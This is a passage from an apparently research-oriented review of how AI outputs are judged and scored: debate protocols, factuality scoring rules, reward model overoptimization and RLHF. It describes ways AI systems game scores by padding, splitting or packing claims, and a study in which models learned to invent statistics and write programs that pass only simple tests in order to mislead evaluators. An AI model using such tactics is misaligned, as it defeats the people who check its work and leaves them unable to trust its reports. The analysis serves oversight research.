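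The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of mistakes that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, he gives each of them a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If the limit on ρ applies in each of d rounds, a false claim loses with probability

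P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρ^d

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, so repeating the debate 191 times would catch it at least 95% of the time. Checking every branch, with 99 sub-claims at each step, would take 970,299 checks.

This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does. But the work is a mathematical proof and includes no experiments on real AI systems or human judges.

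The stability condition excludes arguments in which many parts must all be true. If a conclusion needs all n of its sub-claims to be true, one mistake overturns it, and ρ equals n. A short list is still manageable. If the wall is sound as long as four conditions hold, ρ is 4, about the same as for the 66 papers. For the chain of 1,000 calculations, ρ is 1,000. Grouping them into three levels of ten doesn't help, because 10³ is also 1,000.

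Honest arguments of this kind fail too. If the only known case for a true conclusion depends on 1,000 necessary steps, Bob can object that it is too sensitive, and Alice loses even though she is right. Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. That seems reasonable for a literature review, but the restriction is a bigger problem in engineering, where a structure may be safe only if every one of its many parts holds.

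A cleverer protocol of the same general type would not avoid this problem. Li and colleagues prove that if the only way to use human judgment is to ask a person questions, the number of questions any reliable method needs grows in proportion to ρ^d. Doing better would require using some knowledge of how people reach their judgments, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that the best-known technique for using such knowledge could work with human judges.

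The proof also assumes that correct answers to the sub-claims determine the correct answer to the original claim, and that people can easily verify this for each split. For the flood wall, Alice might list its cost, its height and the number of houses behind it, answer all three correctly and conclude that the wall is sound. The official would have to reject the list because it doesn't mention the ground. If the official accepts it, Bob will never find a false sub-claim, however often he samples the three.

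## How claim verdicts are combined into a score, and what the score rewards

Suppose an official has marked every claim in two flood reports as true or false. Report A makes 10 claims, 9 of them true, and report B makes 40, 34 of them true. To decide which report is better, she needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many verdicts into one score. Common rules rank A and B differently, and each gives an AI different reasons to add claims or leave them out.

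### Counting true claims

The simplest rule is the share of claims that a trusted source supports:

supported share = S / T

Here S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.85.

FActScore uses this rule. Min and colleagues acknowledge that it gives every claim equal weight, and that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts or refusing to answer. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. In the paper's tests, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, but ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the requests and InstructGPT only 0.5%. Counting refusals as zero would have cut ChatGPT's lead from about 16 points to 8.

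The FActScore software has a penalty for short answers. According to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the penalty applies to answers with fewer than ten facts, though users can change that number or switch the penalty off. The software multiplies the supported share by

exp(1 − 10/T)

An answer with five claims, all true, therefore scores 0.37 instead of 1. Report A has ten claims, so the penalty doesn't apply and it still scores higher than B.

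The SAFE paper introduced a scoring rule called F1@K, which also rewards detail. K is the number of supported facts a reader wants.

- precision: P = S / T
- recall: R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- score: F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

If the council wants 40 facts, A has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of 9/40, or 0.225, which gives it a score of 0.36. B's precision and recall are both 0.85, so its score is also 0.85.

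The ranking depends on K, and A would beat B only if K were 9 or less. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers, so including wordier models in the test can raise K for the others. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets K in a more principled way. In its tasks, the user supplies the facts that the text must contain, and K is the number of those facts. An engineer could write such a list for the flood report only if she knew which facts the report should contain.

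The strictest rule is all-or-nothing, which passes a report only if every claim in it is true.

| Rule | Report A (9 of 10) | Report B (34 of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| F1@40 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| All-or-nothing | fail | fail |

The report that omits the ground survey, with its forty true claims, gets full marks under all three rules.

### Giving some items more weight

A rubric can penalise the omission if one of its criteria covers the ground. In HealthBench, where criteria can carry negative points, the score is

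score = points of all criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points

Suppose a flood rubric gives 10 points for discussing the ground, 3 for correct costs and 3 for the correct number of houses, and subtracts 8 for citing an invented source. The report without the survey earns 6 of 16 points, or 0.38. If it also cites an invented source, its score falls to −0.13, lower than the zero a blank page would get.

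In PaperBench's tree of criteria, the score of each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it:

score of branch = Σ (weight × score of sub-branch) / Σ weight

An important item deep in such a tree can have little effect on the overall score. Suppose costs and protection each have a weight of 1, and construction risks have a weight of 2, split equally among access, ground conditions and effects on neighbouring buildings. A report that fails only on ground conditions scores 2/3 for construction risks and 0.83 overall, although the omission could make its recommendation disastrous.

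Many minor checks can also outweigh a few important ones. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) prevents this by sorting the checks into tiers and fixing the weight of each tier, however many checks it contains. For example, a rubric for a report on a flood might have 2 critical checks and 20 checks on background. A report that fails both critical checks and passes the rest scores 0.91 if every check counts equally, but 0.30 if the critical tier carries 70% of the weight. The benchmark also gives partial credit for imprecise statements and penalizes contradictions more than omissions, so that a cautious answer ranks above a confident false one.

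Kartáč and colleagues weight the claims themselves. VetScore's harm ratings run from 1 to 5, and the score is

score = 1 − Σ w^2.426 (1 − v) / Σ w^2.426

Here w is the harm rating, and v is 1 if the cited source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The researchers chose the exponent so that claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight in a text with equally many claims at each rating.

If all ten claims in report A have the same harm rating, the score is 0.90, the same as the supported share. If the false claim is rated 5 and the nine true ones are rated 1, the score falls to 0.15. If one of the true claims is rated 5 and all the other claims, including the false one, are rated 1, the score is 0.98.

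### What each rule gives an AI reason to write

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to add a claim, and there is a probability q that the judge will mark it as supported. Under the supported share, adding the claim raises the expected score only if

q > S / T

For report A, q must be above 90% for an added claim to raise the expected score. A warning that the ground may be unstable, with a 60% chance of being marked as supported, would lower the expected score from 0.90 to 0.87. The AI therefore has reason to leave out uncertain claims even when they matter most to the council. Ignoring any length penalty, its best strategy is to state only the claim it is surest of. Min and colleagues found that later facts in a text were wrong more often than earlier ones, which gives an AI another reason to stop early.

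F1@K creates almost the opposite incentive. While the report has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), and an extra claim pays if

q > F1@K / 2

For report A, q only has to exceed 18%. Adding thirty guesses, each with a 30% chance of being right, would raise its expected score from 0.36 to 0.45, although more than half of its claims would then be false. Once the report has K supported claims, further claims affect only its precision, so the AI should again add only claims it is more confident in than its average claim.

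Both rules reward padding. If report A added thirty obvious facts, such as "the river contains water", its score would be about 0.98 under either rule. Restating one true fact thirty times in different words would also raise the score, unless the system removed the repetitions.

The score also depends on how the system divides text into claims. Suppose one of A's true claims says that the wall is made of concrete, has steel reinforcement and is three metres high. Splitting it into three gives A 11 true claims out of 12 and raises its share from 0.90 to 0.92. Splitting A's false claim into three false ones would lower the share to 0.75. An AI can influence how its claims are counted by putting true details in short separate sentences and packing false ones together. If B's six false claims were combined into one, its share would rise from 0.85 to 0.97, even though every error would still be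 in the text.

All-or-nothing scoring makes splitting claims useless, but it gives an even stronger reason to say little. Each extra claim multiplies the chance of passing by q, so adding claims never helps, and a blank report passes automatically unless the rule requires some content.

Under VetScore's rule, an AI could offset a dangerous mistake by adding easily sourced claims with high harm ratings. The correct emergency telephone number, for example, would be rated 5 because a wrong number could lead to deaths. Adding it to the version of report A that scored 0.15 would raise the score to 0.54, even though the false claim would be just as dangerous as before.

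A rubric removes some of these incentives, because repeating a fact earns no extra points. But the AI gains points by mentioning everything that might be a criterion, and it loses none for irrelevant material unless the rubric has a negative item for it. If the criterion is "discusses ground conditions at both sites", one vague sentence about each site may earn the same points as a careful analysis.

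### Deliberate attempts to inflate the score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*CORE*, 2024) showed how easily padding raises a score. They trained two models, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious or repeated statements. They then scored the biographies with FActScore and with a modified version that ignores uninformative claims.

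| Biographies | FActScore | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2's output contained almost no information, yet it scored 28 points higher than Mistral's honest biographies on the ordinary score. Padding could also hide errors. The researchers made about half of the supported facts in some biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

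CORE gives each claim a weight that depends on how surprising it is:

weight = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

The obvious facts for a biography include "this person exists". A claim that these facts make 99% likely gets a weight of 0.01, and one they make 5% likely gets a weight of 3.0. The system then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. The score is the share of the picked claims that have support. Repeating a fact no longer raises the score, because the repetitions imply one another and only one of them can be picked.

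This fix also lowered the score for ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, even though nobody had padded them. Kartáč and colleagues cite tests on medical text in which CORE often omitted claims. They preferred harm ratings to a filter because a filter might discard a dangerous claim before anyone checks it.

Jiang and colleagues note that their method can't stop every way of inflating a score. For example, a list of true, surprising and varied facts about the town's medieval church would pass the filter but be useless to the council.

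### Training on factuality scores

The padding in those experiments was deliberate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, show that irrelevant detail can also appear when researchers are trying to make a model more accurate. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions that need long factual answers. An automatic checker extracted the claims and searched the web for evidence. The full reward was

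reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported. The second term increases with the number of supported claims, but the logarithm makes each additional one add less. W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer over one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose the weights λ for detail and μ for quality. They measured detail by S instead of F1@K because they considered K somewhat arbitrary.

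Adding 1 to T avoids dividing by zero, but it also changes the incentive. A report that makes a single true claim now scores only 0.5. Report A scores 9/11, or 0.82, and report B scores 34/41, or 0.83, so their order reverses.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred |
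|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on the share of supported claims alone cut unsupported claims by more than half. It did not make the answers less detailed, perhaps because the extra 1 in the formula discourages very short ones. But GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail raised both the share and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o liked those answers even less. The researchers read them and found general facts with little connection to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the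 immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details about his work and then wrote a long, accurate account of immigration law.

A different training method did produce the expected loss of detail. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest share of supported claims, and trained the model to imitate it. That share rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

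The repair that worked was adding to the share a term W, for which a judge compares two whole answers. This raised the preference rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all the gain in accuracy. The score therefore relied partly on the kind of overall judgment that splitting answers into claims was meant to replace.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar safeguard, adding a reward for overall quality, from a model trained on human preferences, and a penalty for excessive length. The penalty discourages inflating the score by padding, whereas the other project rewards detail to discourage inflating it by saying too little.

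No people checked the answers in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Two versions of the same claim checker supplied the training reward and the final scores, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that checker accepts. The results come from one small model, but the drop from 43.5% to 36.9% is hard to dismiss because both measures of factuality improved at the same time.

### Training on rubric scores

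Rubrics can fail as rewards even before an AI learns to exploit them. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained AI systems to search the web and write reports, using rubric trees that another AI had written for each task. At first, a judge looked at one report at a time and marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The total score was close to the maximum in about half of cases, so it could hardly separate good reports from bad ones. The researchers suspect the judge was too generous because it had nothing to compare the report with.

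They next had the judge say whether each report won, tied or lost against a report from a stronger model. The system in training lost almost every time, which again left little to learn from. In the final version, the judge sees both reports together and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. After weighting, the score is

score = J(report) / (J(report) + J(reference))

If the new report earns 0.72 and the reference earns 0.80, the score is 0.47. The researchers convert this score into one of five reward levels, and any report that does at least as well as the reference gets the full reward. So the rubric became useful for open-ended reports only when it was used to compare two of them.

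QUEST also rewards accurate citations, and it combines the two rewards so that citations can't make up for a bad report:

reward = 0.75 × r + 0.25 × f × r

Here r is the rubric reward and f is the share of checkable citations that support their claims. The researchers multiply 0.25 × f by r, so an irrelevant report with perfect citations earns nothing, instead of the 0.25 it would earn if they added 0.25 × f directly. The citation part still gives an AI some reason to say little, since a report with only one safe citation has an f of 1.

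Training with these rewards substantially improved the systems' scores for report writing but slightly lowered their scores on two tests that need more expert reasoning. The gains in report writing are hard to interpret because the training rubrics for open-ended tasks used four broad criteria from DeepResearch Bench, one of the two benchmarks the researchers used to measure those gains. The systems may have learned to write better reports in general, or to do well specifically on those four criteria.

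### Rewarding corrections instead of a total

If the reward depends on how an AI handles claims it has already made, the AI has less reason to make fewer of them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues tried this with Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find factual claims and estimate whether each was false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model could keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes then scored the withdrawal or correction. The researchers multiplied that score by ratings for readability and staying on topic, so a correction that made no sense received little reward.

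The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors in its first draft, 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The researchers sampled 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one.

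The trained model made about as many claims as the original (63.4 per answer, against 63.6). Gemini, another Google model, judged 1,000 pairs of answers on completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them. Both checks used answers without inserted corrections. With inserted corrections, the trained model made 59.1 claims per answer, about 7% fewer than the original, and the researchers report no preference test for those answers. They also found that repeated corrections occasionally made the text break down.

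Gemini labeled the probes' training data and also measured the final reduction, though the researchers checked many of its verdicts by hand. The method's main attraction is its low cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini search the web for every verdict.

### How errors in the verdicts add up

So far the calculations have assumed that every verdict is correct. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all forty are right is

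0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

An all-or-nothing rule would therefore fail 87% of reports whose forty claims are all true. For 90% of these reports to pass, the judge would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each claim. A pass is still evidence that every claim is true, because a report with one false claim would pass only 0.7% of the time.

The supported share is less fragile, since two mistakes in forty verdicts usually change it by at most 0.05. But the judge's errors can still reverse a close ranking. If the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, report B would score higher than report A about 23% of the time and tie with it another 7%, even though A's true share is higher. Errors affect short reports more, because one mistake about A moves its score by 0.10.

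Systems can meet an all-or-nothing standard by deleting doubtful claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested this in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using answers to trivia and encyclopaedia questions. Their system scores each claim by how closely the retrieved documents match both the question and the claim, then removes every claim that scores below a threshold. They set the threshold using questions with marked answers, aiming for at least 95% of the remaining texts to contain no unsupported claim.

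The system met the target in all six combinations of model and question set. Between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers passed, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But filtering kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left between 49% and 90% of the answers empty, and the rule counts an empty answer as a pass. In the worst case, only 9.7% of answers had any content left, and the pass rates imply that at least 29% of those still contained an unsupported claim.

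Each threshold was based on only 30 questions, which partly explains why the filter was so severe. With so few questions, the usual formula for a 95% target sets the threshold by the single most difficult one. More marked answers would allow a less extreme threshold, though the scores would still have to separate true claims from false ones. The official should at least check how much of the flood report the filter left before she trusts the pass.

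### When majorities contradict each other

Using several judges reduces random mistakes, but combining their verdicts can produce a contradiction even if every judge is consistent. Suppose three officials agree that the town should build a wall if and only if the ground is stable and the cost is within budget.

| Judge | Ground is stable | Cost is within budget | Build the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
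| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most officials accept each of the two conditions, but most reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it isn't limited to majority voting. When statements are logically connected in this way, no rule can always produce complete and consistent group verdicts if it allows every consistent combination of individual verdicts, gives all judges equal influence and treats every statement the same way.

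The contradiction can be sharper with a long list of claims. If three judges each reject a different one of the forty claims, every claim still passes by majority vote. A system that combines the votes this way and passes a report only if every claim passes would therefore pass this one, even though all three judges would fail it if they applied the same all-or-nothing rule to their own verdicts.

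The usual solution is to treat the conditions and the conclusion differently. The officials can vote on the conditions and derive the conclusion from the results, or vote on the conclusion and ignore the majorities on the conditions. Suppose each official is right 70% of the time about each condition, their mistakes are independent, and they draw their own conclusions correctly. Voting on the conditions then makes the panel more likely to approve a good wall, with a 61% chance when both conditions hold, compared with 49% when voting on the conclusion. But it also makes the panel more likely to approve a bad wall, with a 17% chance when exactly one condition fails, compared with 11% when voting on the conclusion.

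## What happens when an AI is trained or selected to win the reduced judgment

Padding a report with obvious facts can raise its score on a list of claims. Comparisons and best-of-N don't use such a list, but they have a more general weakness. A judge can be right about most reports and still be wrong about most of the ones she scores highest, because overrating a report helps put it at the top.

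### Why the highest scores can mislead

Suppose half of an AI's flood reports are sound, and an official scores each report on a scale with no upper limit. Sound reports average 7 points, with a standard deviation of 1. Unsound ones average 5, with a standard deviation of 2, because some are obviously bad and others are unusually persuasive. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a sound report outscores an unsound one 81% of the time, so the official looks like a good judge.

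About 70% of the reports that score above 8 are sound, but only about 18% of those that score above 10 are. The highest-scoring of ten reports usually scores a little over 8, so picking it is better than picking one at random. The highest-scoring of a thousand nearly always scores above 10, so it is probably one of the persuasive bad ones.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyses best-of-N as this kind of race between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Depending on the two sets of scores, sampling more candidates can steadily improve results or lead to reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while quality falls. The paper also derives a warning sign from the scores alone, so a developer could stop sampling in time without knowing which answers are correct. However, the method is designed for scores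 that separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How far selection moves the AI's output

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, but it changes which outputs reach the council, so it is a form of optimisation. Researchers measure its strength by how far the selected outputs diverge from the model's ordinary ones, usually with Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure takes the ratio of each output's probability with selection to its probability without selection, and averages the log of that ratio over the selected outputs.

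Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. If there are no ties, best-of-N makes that output N × u^(N−1) times as likely as a single draw does. With 16 candidates, the highest-scoring output becomes 16 times as likely, while one in the middle of the range becomes 2,048 times less likely. Averaging the log over the winners gives

divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

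For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logs). It rises to 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000, so each extra nat takes nearly three times as many candidates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to track what happens to true quality. Human verdicts on so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then used each smaller model to select the best of N candidates. This let them compare the small model's score for each winner with the "true" score from the large one.

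The small model's scores kept rising with N, but the true scores rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, they followed

true quality = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, true quality is 0.90 with 16 candidates, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose this formula using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

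The fall suggests that some outputs get scores far above what they deserve, as the persuasive bad reports do, because random scoring errors alone would not explain it. If errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, the winner's score overstates its quality, but its expected quality still rises with its score. When quality and error vary equally, for example, an output that scores one point higher is on average half a point better.

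Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. Quality also rose and then fell when Gao and colleagues trained the AI on the rewards instead of selecting among its outputs. The trained AI had to diverge much further from the original model to reach the same quality, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Penalizing this divergence had the same effect as stopping the training early.

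### What newer experiments find

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and tested how much additional comparisons help. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the humans. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each trained model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

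The best true quality that selection could reach grew very slowly, roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the choices. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

The researchers also prove a limit for a simplified version of the problem:

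gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 50, the second term in the minimum is log 101, or about 4.6 nats. Best-of-N reaches that divergence with about 270 candidates, and any further selection can't raise the limit. A town with a reward model trained on few relevant comparisons would therefore gain little from generating thousands of reports.

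Serious mistakes can also become more common while average quality improves. Rho and Lee used 1,000 prompts from film reviews and counted how often the selected text was unacceptable but the reward model rated it good. That happened 104 times with one candidate per prompt and 210 times with 32, even though average true quality improved. For a council that needs one safe recommendation, the increase in these mistakes may matter more than the better average.

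One remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the scores of unusual answers before choosing. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes it, a large N produces answers of a kind that the reward model rarely saw in training, so its scores for them are unreliable. Pessimism could also lower the score of the one unusual report that found the survey.

Current AI judges often do well when choosing among a modest number of candidates. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges use rubrics to choose among answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions. The average improvement over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 points with forty, with no sign of a decline. But selecting from forty candidates produces only 2.7 nats of divergence. Another AI model graded the winners, so any mistakes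 it shared with the judges would have counted as improvements.

### Training on human approval

The experiments so far used models in place of people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes an AI's mistakes harder for people to detect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for such training.

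In one task, the AI chose between two answers to a question from the QuALITY reading test and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters using three different rewards. Two were for the reading task and came from reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on people's choices between chatbot answers. For programming, the researchers lacked enough human verdicts, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

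The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program to judge outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
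|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Choices between chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. Most evaluators made more mistakes after the AI was trained, although they spent at least as long on each output. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the AI became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

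The trained models learned to invent convincing statistics and quotations and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read but better at passing simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that faults in the setup produced much of this effect. The training code cut each story to about a tenth of its length. When GPT-4o checked the shortened stories, 86% to 88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories. The AI therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could favour only arguments that sounded right.

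Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used choices between chatbot answers, with full stories and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they brought back the shortened stories, the new model's accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment. So the choice of model may also have contributed to the original result.

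They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't test human evaluators again. In the programming task, about a third of the problems were also cut short, but they didn't retrain that model to see whether this mattered. They accept that training on approval gives an AI a reason to mislead, and dispute only how strongly the original experiments show it.

Given their criticism, the original numbers are a poor guide to well-run training, where an AI can often earn approval by being right. But an AI that writes a flood report without access to the survey is in much the same position as the model with the shortened stories, so training it on the official's approval would mainly teach it to write a more convincing report.

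### Does a more accurate judge produce a better AI?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge that agrees more often with reference verdicts also trains a better model. Three stronger models set the reference verdicts by majority vote on whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric. The judges being tested supplied the rewards for training two small models. In one version they answered true or false for each criterion, and in another they gave a rating from 0 to 10.

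Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 that used the stronger judge. Yet that judge agreed less with the reference verdicts when it gave ratings. Many of the differences between the trained models were small, such as 0.164 against 0.158 on HealthBench, so the evidence that training with ratings works better is modest.

The likely explanation is that ratings produce fewer ties. In training, the model wrote eight answers to each question and learned from the differences between their rewards. If the official marks the same criteria "true" for all eight flood reports, the reports get the same reward and the AI learns nothing from them. If she rated the reports instead, she might score one higher for covering construction risks slightly better, even if her exact numbers were less accurate.

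In other tests, more accurate judges also tended to train better models. Having the judge mark all the criteria at once, instead of one at a time, reduced its agreement with the reference verdicts in seven of eight settings, and the resulting models did better in only six of 16 comparisons. Judges that gave the verdict before explaining it usually produced the best models and had the highest agreement in five of eight settings. Agreement with reference verdicts is therefore useful evidence about a judge, but it can't replace testing the model that the judge trains.

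The experiments on selection don't settle the question. Both judges picked answers that were better than a single draw, but the researchers didn't test whether closer agreement with the reference verdicts led to better picks. Models also supplied the reference verdicts and graded the final answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that AI systems and their evaluators can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or declines. Having an engineer check a sample of flood reports would be such a test.

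### Can a rival protect the judge?

Supporters of debate reply that these failures happen because nobody challenges the AI. They argue that a rival AI rewarded for persuading the judge has a reason to expose persuasive mistakes, so such mistakes should succeed less often as the debaters improve.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate copies of itself. The questions came from the harder part of QuALITY. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

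In each debate, both sides made an opening speech, then a second after reading the opponent's first. During training, the researchers sampled two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and taught the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The training did not use information about which answers were correct. For comparison, the researchers trained consultants, which are models that argue for an assigned answer without an opponent.

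Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The consultant also became more persuasive, and its success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

The debaters learned to quote about twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. A different judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). This suggests the consultants had partly learned to exploit the first judge, while the debaters had learned arguments that work more generally.

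However, most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides, as these averages over several stages of training show.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters | 77% |

Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals mattered. Judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and neither could answer the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the value of competition during training and comparison during judging than for the idea that a rival exposes mistakes.

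The judge was a more capable model than the debaters and was disadvantaged only by being unable to read the story, unlike an official who lacks an engineer's skills. Every debate also had a correct answer on one side and a story that could support it, whereas two AIs debating the flood defences could both lack the survey.

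## Do results from fixed choices carry over to answers the AI writes itself?

In most early experiments on debate, the judge chose between two answers, one of which was guaranteed to be right. The official has no such guarantee, because the AI writes the flood reports itself and all of them may be wrong. Researchers have since let AIs choose which answer to defend and then write answers of their own. Under these conditions, debate sometimes helps the judge, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes misleads her.

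### Debates between two supplied answers

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people argue for rival answers to a reading question before a judge who couldn't see the story. They compared this with consultancy, where one person argues unopposed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In the 2024 study, human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better with debate.

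Part of the benefit came from the quotations. Elasky and colleagues note in their review of this work that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage herself. The 2023 judges also started without strong opinions, and Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or on harder questions that require more specialised knowledge.

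*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied judges who began with a belief, and reached the result given in its title. The researchers had to give the AI judges their beliefs through instructions, and some debaters were only slightly more capable than the judges. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use AI judges in place of people, as most of those below do.

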